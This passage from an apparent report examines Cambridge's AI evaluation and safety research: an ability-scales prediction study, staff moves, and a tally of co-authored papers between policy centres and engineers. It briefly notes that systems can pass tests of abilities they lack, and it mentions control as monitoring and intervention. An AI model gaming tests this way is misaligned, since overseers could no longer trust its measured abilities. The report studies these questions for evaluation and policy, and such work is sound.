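On familiar tasks, the predictor trained on the ratings was no better than the fine-tuned model at telling successes from failures, but its probabilities were more accurate. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training the predictor took about four seconds on a laptop chip, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model.

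The hardest test was to predict results on whole benchmarks that the program had never seen. Discrimination with the ratings fell to 0.75, and the other two programs did much worse. At 0.75, if a model gets one new question right and another wrong, the ratings put the two in the correct order three times out of four. That can help a company decide which questions to pass on to a person, but it is much weaker than the claim in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) that the method can predict performance on "any tasks". The study covered only English questions with answers that a grader could check.

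The main prediction test also gives the ability profiles weaker support than it seems to, because the program doesn't use them. It learns from the ratings and the model's past results. Its accuracy is good evidence that the ratings capture what makes questions hard, but only indirect evidence that a logical ability score of 4.3 reflects an ability the model really has. The fraudsters in the arena show that a system can pass many tests of an ability it lacks.

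Two design choices may have made the results look tidier than they would in real use. Zhou and colleagues dropped more than a quarter of the questions they had collected, mostly because GPT-4o judged them flawed or because two AI graders disagreed about an answer, yet people often ask AI systems messy questions like these. The levels are also meant to be proportional, with level 4 twice as demanding as level 2, but they rest on the rule of thumb about how many people could answer. Nobody has yet checked that rule on a large sample of people, which Zhou and colleagues left for future work.

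By late 2026 the most pressing limitation is that the questions are too easy. Very few are at level 5 or above, and OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, answered 84% of the whole set correctly. Some of o1's ability scores are above 5 only because the fitted curve extends past the data. Models have improved greatly since o1. The scales can be extended upwards without changing the older results, but until someone adds enough harder questions, they will be of little use for finding the limits of current models.

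They also measure whether a model answers correctly, not whether it behaves safely. Zhou and colleagues suggested using profiles to refuse questions beyond a model's reliable range and to direct red teams to its weak points, but left scales for safety and fairness to later work. One of the study's authors argued in *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* that the method could make AI models safer, while admitting a likely bias. Its first uses have been more modest. *Scales++* (2025) used 16 of the scales to pick small sets of test questions, which makes testing cheaper. Hernández-Orallo, Pacchiardi and Cheke have since started building a benchmark for AI agents that do data science, with Open Philanthropy funding.

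### From testing to policy

The programme studies what passing a test would prove about an AI system, which regulators have to decide if they want to require tests. Its work has reached government mainly through Hernández-Orallo. He reports on his website that he sits on the scientific panel of the EU AI Office, which oversees the European Union's rules for general-purpose models. He also lists a paper in *Science*, led by that office, on how to keep risk evaluations proportionate, comments on the EU's code of practice for AI developers, and a review of parts of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. In 2021 he wrote a chapter for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on which AI capabilities to test and how.

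These serious appointments suggest that officials value his advice, but they don't show that it changed any rules. Some of the credit also belongs to Valencia, since he joined a US government consortium on AI safety through his institute there.

The papers Hernández-Orallo wrote with policy researchers are better evidence of collaboration. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh followed their 2019 paper for SafeAI with another in 2020, written with Shahar Avin, Jess Whittlestone and Fernando Martínez-Plumed of Valencia, on which safety problems go with which kinds of AI. In 2021 Hernández-Orallo, Loe, Cheke, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others proposed a way to measure how general an intelligence is. In 2022 Hernández-Orallo, Burden, Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others studied how useful and safe language models are when ordinary people write the prompts.

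The four papers appeared over four years, each with four or five authors from an overlapping group. None is a joint paper with the machine learning groups, because no author was from Engineering or the Computer Laboratory. If technical and governance researchers in Cambridge formed one community, their papers should show similar repeated co-authorship between the two fields.

The two kinds of work have since moved closer together. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists Kinds of Intelligence alongside AI: Futures and Responsibility, the long-term safety programme that Ó hÉigeartaigh directs. Hernández-Orallo gives his address as Mill Lane, where governance researchers can ask someone in the same building what a test result means.

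### Valencia, psychology and one engineer

The *Nature* study had 26 authors. According to the supplement by Zhou and colleagues, seven were affiliated with CFI and seven with Valencia, including two affiliated with both. Four were at Microsoft Research Asia. Two of the CFI authors were also in Cambridge's Department of Psychology. Other Cambridge authors included two researchers from the Psychometrics Centre in the business school and a linguist. One author, Katherine Collins, came from Engineering, and none came from the Computer Laboratory.

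The business school described the study as led by Cambridge, which overstates the university's role. Lexin Zhou, the first author, listed CFI as the first affiliation in 2025 but Princeton in 2026, and the three corresponding authors were Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and Xing Xie of Microsoft.

This is a joint paper because Collins was in Engineering and Pacchiardi, Burden and Jonathan Prunty were at CFI, though Collins was one engineer among 26 authors. She is listed fourth, ahead of most of the people from Valencia and Microsoft, so she probably did a fair amount of the work. She was a natural choice because she had already led a study of how to evaluate language models on mathematics by having people interact with them.

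By then CFI could also do research on AI evaluation without outside help. In 2025 Burden, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and Marko Tešić, who all had posts at CFI, published a paper comparing approaches to AI evaluation. The Centre for Science and Policy lists Tešić as a research associate at CFI.

It makes sense that people who wanted to measure abilities went to psychologists, who have been doing it for over a century. CBL's absence from the earlier work is harder to explain, because the 2023 method uses Bayesian inference, one of CBL's main subjects. Burden and colleagues did the calculations with a free software library, so perhaps they never needed an expert. Their choice of partners may also reflect the programme's first years, when Hernández-Orallo was already a member and nobody from CBL was.

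With its own technical staff, CFI had less reason to look for engineers, at least for questions about testing. Those staff mostly study systems built by others. They can tell a policy researcher that a model's memory is poor or that a benchmark is misleading, but anyone at the centres who wanted to change how a model learns still needed a group like David Krueger's.

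## 2024 to 2026: departures, new university bodies and a count of joint papers

Krueger left Cambridge in 2024 for the University of Montreal. He stayed affiliated with CSER, but any paper he now writes with its staff is a collaboration between Cambridge and Montreal rather than one within Cambridge. CSER's January 2025 staff list gives his role as research affiliate, while his biography at Mila describes him as a "Core Academic Member" of the centre.

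When he moved, Cambridge lost the engineering group whose stated purpose was closest to CSER's. His departure probably had less effect on co-authorship, because Adrian Weller, who had written papers with the centres' staff since 2018, stayed.

### Where the other people went

Weller's page at ai@cam, a university-wide AI initiative, lists him as a director of research in machine learning in the Department of Engineering and as a programme director at CFI. The team page of CHIA, the institute's more technical centre, also lists him. Neither page is dated, so he may since have given up one of these titles, but there is no sign that he has left.

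Zoubin Ghahramani is now a vice president of research at Google DeepMind and keeps his Cambridge chair, according to the Royal Society's *Professor Zoubin Ghahramani FRS*. His DeepMind role changed little for joint work, because he had been mostly in industry since 2017 and is not an author of any known joint paper. It is unclear whether he is still CFI's deputy director. The Institute for Technology and Humanity did not list him among its academic staff in May 2026.

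In May 2024 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) announced that Shahar Avin would join the government's AI Safety Institute on secondment, to lead grants for research on protecting society from risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. His partners included the Alan Turing Institute, where Weller also had a post. The secondment must have left Avin less time for papers in Cambridge, but it gave him a say in which researchers got funding. By May 2026 he was an assistant research professor at CSER. Krueger had worked for an earlier form of the AI Safety Institute in 2023, so both men did some of their most practical work on AI safety outside the university.

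Haydn Belfield was on CSER's staff in January 2025, and an undated ai@cam page, the University of Cambridge's *Haydn Belfield*, lists him under CFI. He does not appear among the institute's academic staff in May 2026. He may have left by then, or the list may just omit people with his kind of contract. If he did leave, the centres lost a main author of all three works on verifying claims and governing computing power.

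Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh moved from running CSER to running a programme that it shares with CFI. Much of his recent work is with researchers in China, and he co-chairs a governance programme at the World AI Conference, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*. That makes him a valuable contact for an engineer who wants to know what other governments think, but it pulls his collaborations away from Cambridge. (Conference biographies are an unreliable guide to all this. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Seán Ó HÉIGEARTAIGH* (2025) has him as CSER's director in its heading and as the director of the shared programme in its text.)

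The most recent to leave is Henry Shevlin, one of CFI's best-known philosophers, who co-directs its Kinds of Intelligence programme. In May 2026 he joined CFI's best-known engineer at Google DeepMind, where his role covers machine consciousness and readiness for general AI. He kept a part-time post at CFI, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*.

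### Three bodies that might hold the links together

Ó hÉigeartaigh's programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, is a collaboration between CFI and CSER. Its staff study how AI could have extreme or long-lasting effects, look for interventions that would help across many possible futures, and work to get policies adopted. Its home page doesn't say who funds it, and no technical department is a partner. An engineer could join one of its projects, but the programme itself connects two centres that already shared staff, buildings and many papers.

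The Institute for Technology and Humanity says on its website that it fosters collaboration by putting CSER, CFI and CHIA in one place. CHIA describes the institute more modestly, saying that each centre continues its own work there and that new collaborations can form "where opportunities arise". The university gave no budget when it launched the institute in 2023.

The institute's two directors are Stephen Cave, a philosopher, and Anna Korhonen, a professor of natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with human language) who also directs CHIA. Korhonen's chair is in the Faculty of Modern and Medieval Languages and Linguistics, so the institute can have a technically expert co-director without any tie to Engineering or the Computer Laboratory.

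The Institute for Technology and Humanity has also begun to hire technical people of its own. It has announced six new faculty members, two for each centre. Umang Bhatt joined CHIA to work on trustworthy AI, and Alexandru Marcoci joined CSER to study how AI affects social and democratic institutions. The other four work on cognitive science, infectious disease, ethical design, and the psychology of how people respond to AI.

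Bhatt's career best shows what a link between Engineering and a centre can produce. He did his doctorate in CBL's Machine Learning Group, advised by Weller, and was a student fellow at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) from 2019 to 2023, according to the centre's page *Umang Bhatt*. A profile from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, also titled *Umang Bhatt*, lists a doctoral scholarship from CFI for the same years. CFI therefore helped to train an engineer who later took a faculty job in the institute that CFI now belongs to.

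Bhatt was a doctoral student in Engineering when his 2019 study of explainability came out, so the paper counts as having two engineers and nobody whose main work was at CFI.

Bhatt's website lists an incoming doctoral student whom he will supervise jointly with Weller, so one supervisor is in the institute and the other in Engineering. The arrangement may not last, because MBZUAI lists Bhatt as an affiliated professor and refers to his Cambridge post in the past tense, although his own website still lists the post as current.

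ai@cam is the only one of the three bodies with people from Engineering, CSER and CFI on its pages. Besides Weller and Belfield, ai@cam lists Avin, under CSER. The university set it up to support the development of AI for science and society, a much wider purpose than safety, and described the institute as closely tied to it. A biography on a team page is about as weak as evidence of collaboration gets, though. It shows that ai@cam could introduce these three people to each other, and they had been writing together since before 2021.

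### The end of the Leverhulme grant

Price called the £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust CFI's core funding. It was to last ten years, and ten years from the centre's launch was October 2026. A web search in December 2026 found no announcement of replacement funding. A single search is weak evidence that there is none, and funders often let a centre spend what is left after the official end date.

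CFI has acted as if it expects to continue. It appointed Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance, as research professor and executive director, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*. Cave remained academic director. Two of the institute's six new faculty members went to CFI. It also runs two master's courses in AI ethics, whose fees may cover some of its costs.

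The loss could matter more for engineers than for philosophers. Leverhulme money that came through CFI helped pay for Weller's research. Bhatt credits CFI's Trust and Transparency project with supporting his own research, through donations from the Leverhulme Trust and Google DeepMind. A centre with a smaller budget will probably protect its own staff first, and an engineer with a fellowship and a post at the Turing Institute needs its money less than a philosopher on a fixed-term contract does.

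### Joint work in 2025 and 2026

The only confirmed joint paper from these two years is the *Nature* study of general scales by Zhou and colleagues, to which Katherine Collins of CBL contributed.

A second work may include contributors from both sides. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out what researchers from 11 countries thought the field should study. More than 100 people attended the conference that led to it. The contributors include Ó hÉigeartaigh, listed under CSER, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, listed under "University of Cambridge" with no department. Rajkumar was one of the main writers of the 2023 paper on agentic systems, so he may well have belonged to a technical department, but the entry doesn't establish this.

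The document sorts technical safety research into assessing risks, building systems that behave as specified, and control, which means monitoring systems and intervening once people are using them. The categories overlap. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons falls under building if the system includes the filter, and under control if the system is only the language model. Song and colleagues also looked for results that rivals would want to share, and compared them with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange.

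A committee of eight, including Stuart Russell, wrote the first draft, and participants then sent comments over several rounds, so Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rajkumar could each have contributed without discussing it with the other. The agenda's sources are a stronger connection to Cambridge. Song and colleagues built on the *International AI Safety Report* and 13 other research agendas, including the 2024 survey from Krueger's group. That survey was a joint work from Cambridge, and it helped to shape the international agenda after its senior author had moved to Montreal.

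### The joint works and consortium reports

Weller co-wrote two less familiar works that belong in the count. *Mapping Intelligence* (2018) is about how to chart different kinds of intelligence. Sankalp Bhatnagar was its first author, and Avin, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were among the others. The second work is "The Technology", a 2020 chapter in the handbook *The Law of Artificial Intelligence*. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) lists the chapter among Weller's publications. His only co-author was John Zerilli, whom the Centre for Science and Policy names as a research associate at CFI in its membership list. Zerilli's main job in 2020 was therefore probably at CFI, but the list is undated.

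With these two, ten works meet the definition of a joint paper. The table also lists two consortium reports that do not meet it, and gives each author's position in the author list where known.

| Year | Work | Authors | From the two centres | From the technical departments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cave and colleagues, on machine ethics | 4 | 3 (1st to 3rd) | 1 (Weller, 4th) |
| 2018 | Bhatnagar and colleagues, on mapping intelligence | 16 | At least 3 (3rd, 4th, 10th) | 1 (Weller, 14th) |
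| 2018 | Brundage and colleagues, on malicious use (not joint) | 26 | 4 (2nd, 16th to 18th) | 0 |
| 2020 | Zerilli and Weller, law chapter | 2 | Probably 1 (1st) | 1 (Weller, 2nd) |
| 2020 | Brundage and colleagues, on verifiable claims | 59 | At least 3 (2nd, 4th, 42nd) | 1 (Weller, 46th) |
| 2021 | Avin and colleagues, in *Science* | 12 | 2 (1st, 2nd) | 2 (Weller, 6th; Krueger, 9th) |
| 2022 | Whittlestone and colleagues, evidence on computing | 5 | 1 (2nd) | 1 (Collins, 3rd) |
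| 2023 | Chan and colleagues, on agentic systems | 22 | At least 1 (15th) | At least 3 (Collins, 13th; Weller, 20th; Krueger, 21st) |
| 2024 | Sastry and colleagues, on computing power | 19 | 2 (3rd, 16th) | 1 (Weller, 17th) |
| 2024 | Anwar and colleagues, survey of open problems | 42 | Probably 2, both advisers | At least 2 (Anwar, 1st; Krueger, last) |
| 2025 | Song and colleagues, Singapore (not confirmed as joint) | More than 100 | 1 | None confirmed |
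| 2026 | Zhou and colleagues, on general scales | 26 | At least 3 (highest 2nd) | 1 (Collins, 4th) |

An author's position in the list means different things in different papers. Cave and colleagues listed their names alphabetically, Bhatnagar and colleagues nearly did, and some of the names on the agentic-systems paper are in random order. The table also misses any joint paper that neither the centres nor the engineers publicise on their own pages, and it is least complete for 2025 and 2026 because new papers take time to appear there.

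All ten joint works have at least one of three engineers as an author: Weller on seven, Krueger on three and Collins on three. (Krueger also contributed to the 2020 report, but from Montreal.) Five of the ten would no longer be joint without Weller, but all ten would still be joint without Krueger, because each has another author from Engineering. This count understates Krueger's importance, since the agentic-systems paper and the survey would probably not exist without him or his group. Weller remained after Krueger left.

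Weller co-wrote four works with Avin, three with Belfield, and two each with Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Collins co-wrote two with John Burden of both centres. These repeated collaborations are evidence of continuity, though most were on works with so many authors that the pair may have had little to do with each other.

Only three of the ten papers, those on machine ethics, law and computing evidence, have fewer than twelve authors. The last of these dates from 2022.

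### The share of joint papers on CSER's list

The number of joint works has to be compared with a total to show how large a part they are of what the centres do. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists related publications on its AI page, which makes a convenient sample. Of the written works there, 35 have titles and authors. Five are about other subjects (two on animal brains and behaviour, two on predicting whether scientific results will replicate, and one on a telescope that photographs black holes), which leaves 30.

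Five of the 30 papers (17%) are joint, and Weller is an author of all five. They are the 2018 paper on mapping intelligence, the 2020 report, the article in *Science*, the paper on agentic systems and the report on computing power.

The list gives no affiliations, so this count relies on other sources for where each person worked, and it could miss a Cambridge engineer with an unfamiliar name. The count also depends on who is considered technical. Korhonen co-wrote one of the 30 papers, on the generality of AI models that handle both text and images, and counting her as technical would raise the share to 20%.

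The sample is lopsided. Many entries on the page are blank, and because CSER chose the entries, the page leaves out five of the ten known joint works, including all three of the small ones. On the other hand, a centre has good reason to display its most prominent reports, which are the ones with many institutions on the author list. The true share for both centres could be somewhat higher or lower than 17%, and finding out would require a full bibliography.

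Nineteen of the 30 papers have six authors or fewer, and none of these is joint. José Hernández-Orallo, the computer scientist from Valencia, co-wrote ten of the nineteen and thirteen of the 30. The centres' staff were clearly willing to write small papers with a technical researcher year after year, but they mostly did so with one whose university was in Spain.

The obvious published comparison is Roytburg and Miller's study of AI safety and AI ethics, which found that 16.9% of links between co-authors crossed from one category to the other. The match with the Cambridge figure of 17% is a coincidence, because they counted pairs of people across a dozen conferences, while the Cambridge figure counts papers. The 2020 report counts as one joint paper in the Cambridge figure, but its 59 authors form 1,711 pairs, of which only three (less than 0.2%) join Weller to someone known to have been at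 the centres. The study's categories also differ from the Cambridge ones, since much governance work is about safety and some ethics work is technical.

Hernández-Orallo is a fairer but imperfect baseline. He and Weller are both technical researchers who had appointments at CFI and wrote with Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh. But CFI had a whole programme on measuring intelligence, so he had more colleagues there who shared his interests than Weller did.

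### Technical safety research on CSER's AI page

According to the text above that list of publications, technical safety research in machine learning is "being led by teams at OpenAI, DeepMind, and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI", the last of which is Russell's group at Berkeley. The text mentions no Cambridge laboratory.

The page is undated. It mentions AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind announced in October 2017, and calls Stephen Hawking an adviser to CSER, which suggests that part was written before he died in March 2018. At that time the sentence about OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley was a fair summary, and Krueger was still in Montreal. Other parts are newer. The page mentions research on pandemic response and lists publications up to at least February 2024, when the report on computing power came out.

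CSER kept adding to the page for years after Krueger started an alignment group in Engineering, and listed one of the group's papers there, but did not add the group to the sentence about who leads the field. This may mean little, because university web pages are often neglected and a small new group would not have belonged in a sentence with OpenAI anyway. Without an earlier copy to compare, nobody can tell whether CSER's staff reviewed the sentence and kept it or never looked at it again. Still, if CSER had thought of the engineers as partners, it could easily have mentioned them there.

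### For and against closer integration

The institute's leaders are the clearest advocates of bringing the work together. At its launch, Korhonen told the University of Cambridge that the institute would unite people who develop AI with people who study its implications, and that the humanities and social sciences should inform AI's development. Cave argued that regulators need to know how AI is likely to change over five or ten years, or they risk writing rules for obsolete technology. Dorian Peters, a designer who was then an associate director of CFI, wanted to "integrate all the centres even more". She was already spending two days a week at Imperial College, working to bring CFI's ideas into engineering practice.

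Cave's argument is the strongest. A rule that sets a fixed threshold of computing power, for example, goes out of date as algorithms improve, and the engineers who train models will usually notice first. But all three were speaking about centres inside their own institute, and Peters's work with engineers was in London. Their reasons apply just as well to Engineering and the Computer Laboratory, which remained outside the institute.

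One reason to keep some distance is independence. Governance researchers have to judge AI companies, and Cambridge's machine learning professors often work for them, as Ghahramani has for Google and Uber. A policy group that depended on these colleagues might go easier on their employers. This worry is sensible, but separating CFI from Engineering would do little to address it, because Google DeepMind has given money to a CFI project and hired Shevlin directly. CFI would need rules on gifts and second jobs however few papers its staff wrote with engineers.

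Another reason is that the two fields accept different kinds of evidence. Reviewers at a machine learning conference expect an experiment or a proof. Policy researchers often have to give advice before an experiment is possible, as Brundage and colleagues did on malicious use in 2018. A paper written for both groups can end up with a weak experiment and a vague recommendation. Song and colleagues left policy research out of the Singapore document, even though they wrote that technical solutions alone could not make AI safe. They did not explain why, but contributors from rival countries and companies probably found it easier to agree on how to test a model than on who should be allowed to build one.

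Careers may matter more than either. A doctoral student in machine learning needs first-author papers at the field's main conferences, and being listed forty-sixth on a policy report will not help much with a job application. Weller could join such projects without hurting his career because he already had a senior post. Philosophers face the same pressure, since they get more credit for an article they wrote alone than for one they wrote with three others in an engineering journal.

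Bhatt built a career on work between the fields, but his faculty job in Cambridge was in the new institute, not in the department that trained him. If such careers usually go this way, the institute will end up with the people who can do both kinds of work, and engineers who want to stay in Engineering will still have little reason to write papers with its members. Joint supervision avoids some of this, because the student gets a technical thesis and contact with the other field, and neither supervisor has to change what they publish. Bhatt and Weller's arrangement is a small trial of the idea, provided Bhatt stays in Cambridge long enough to complete it.
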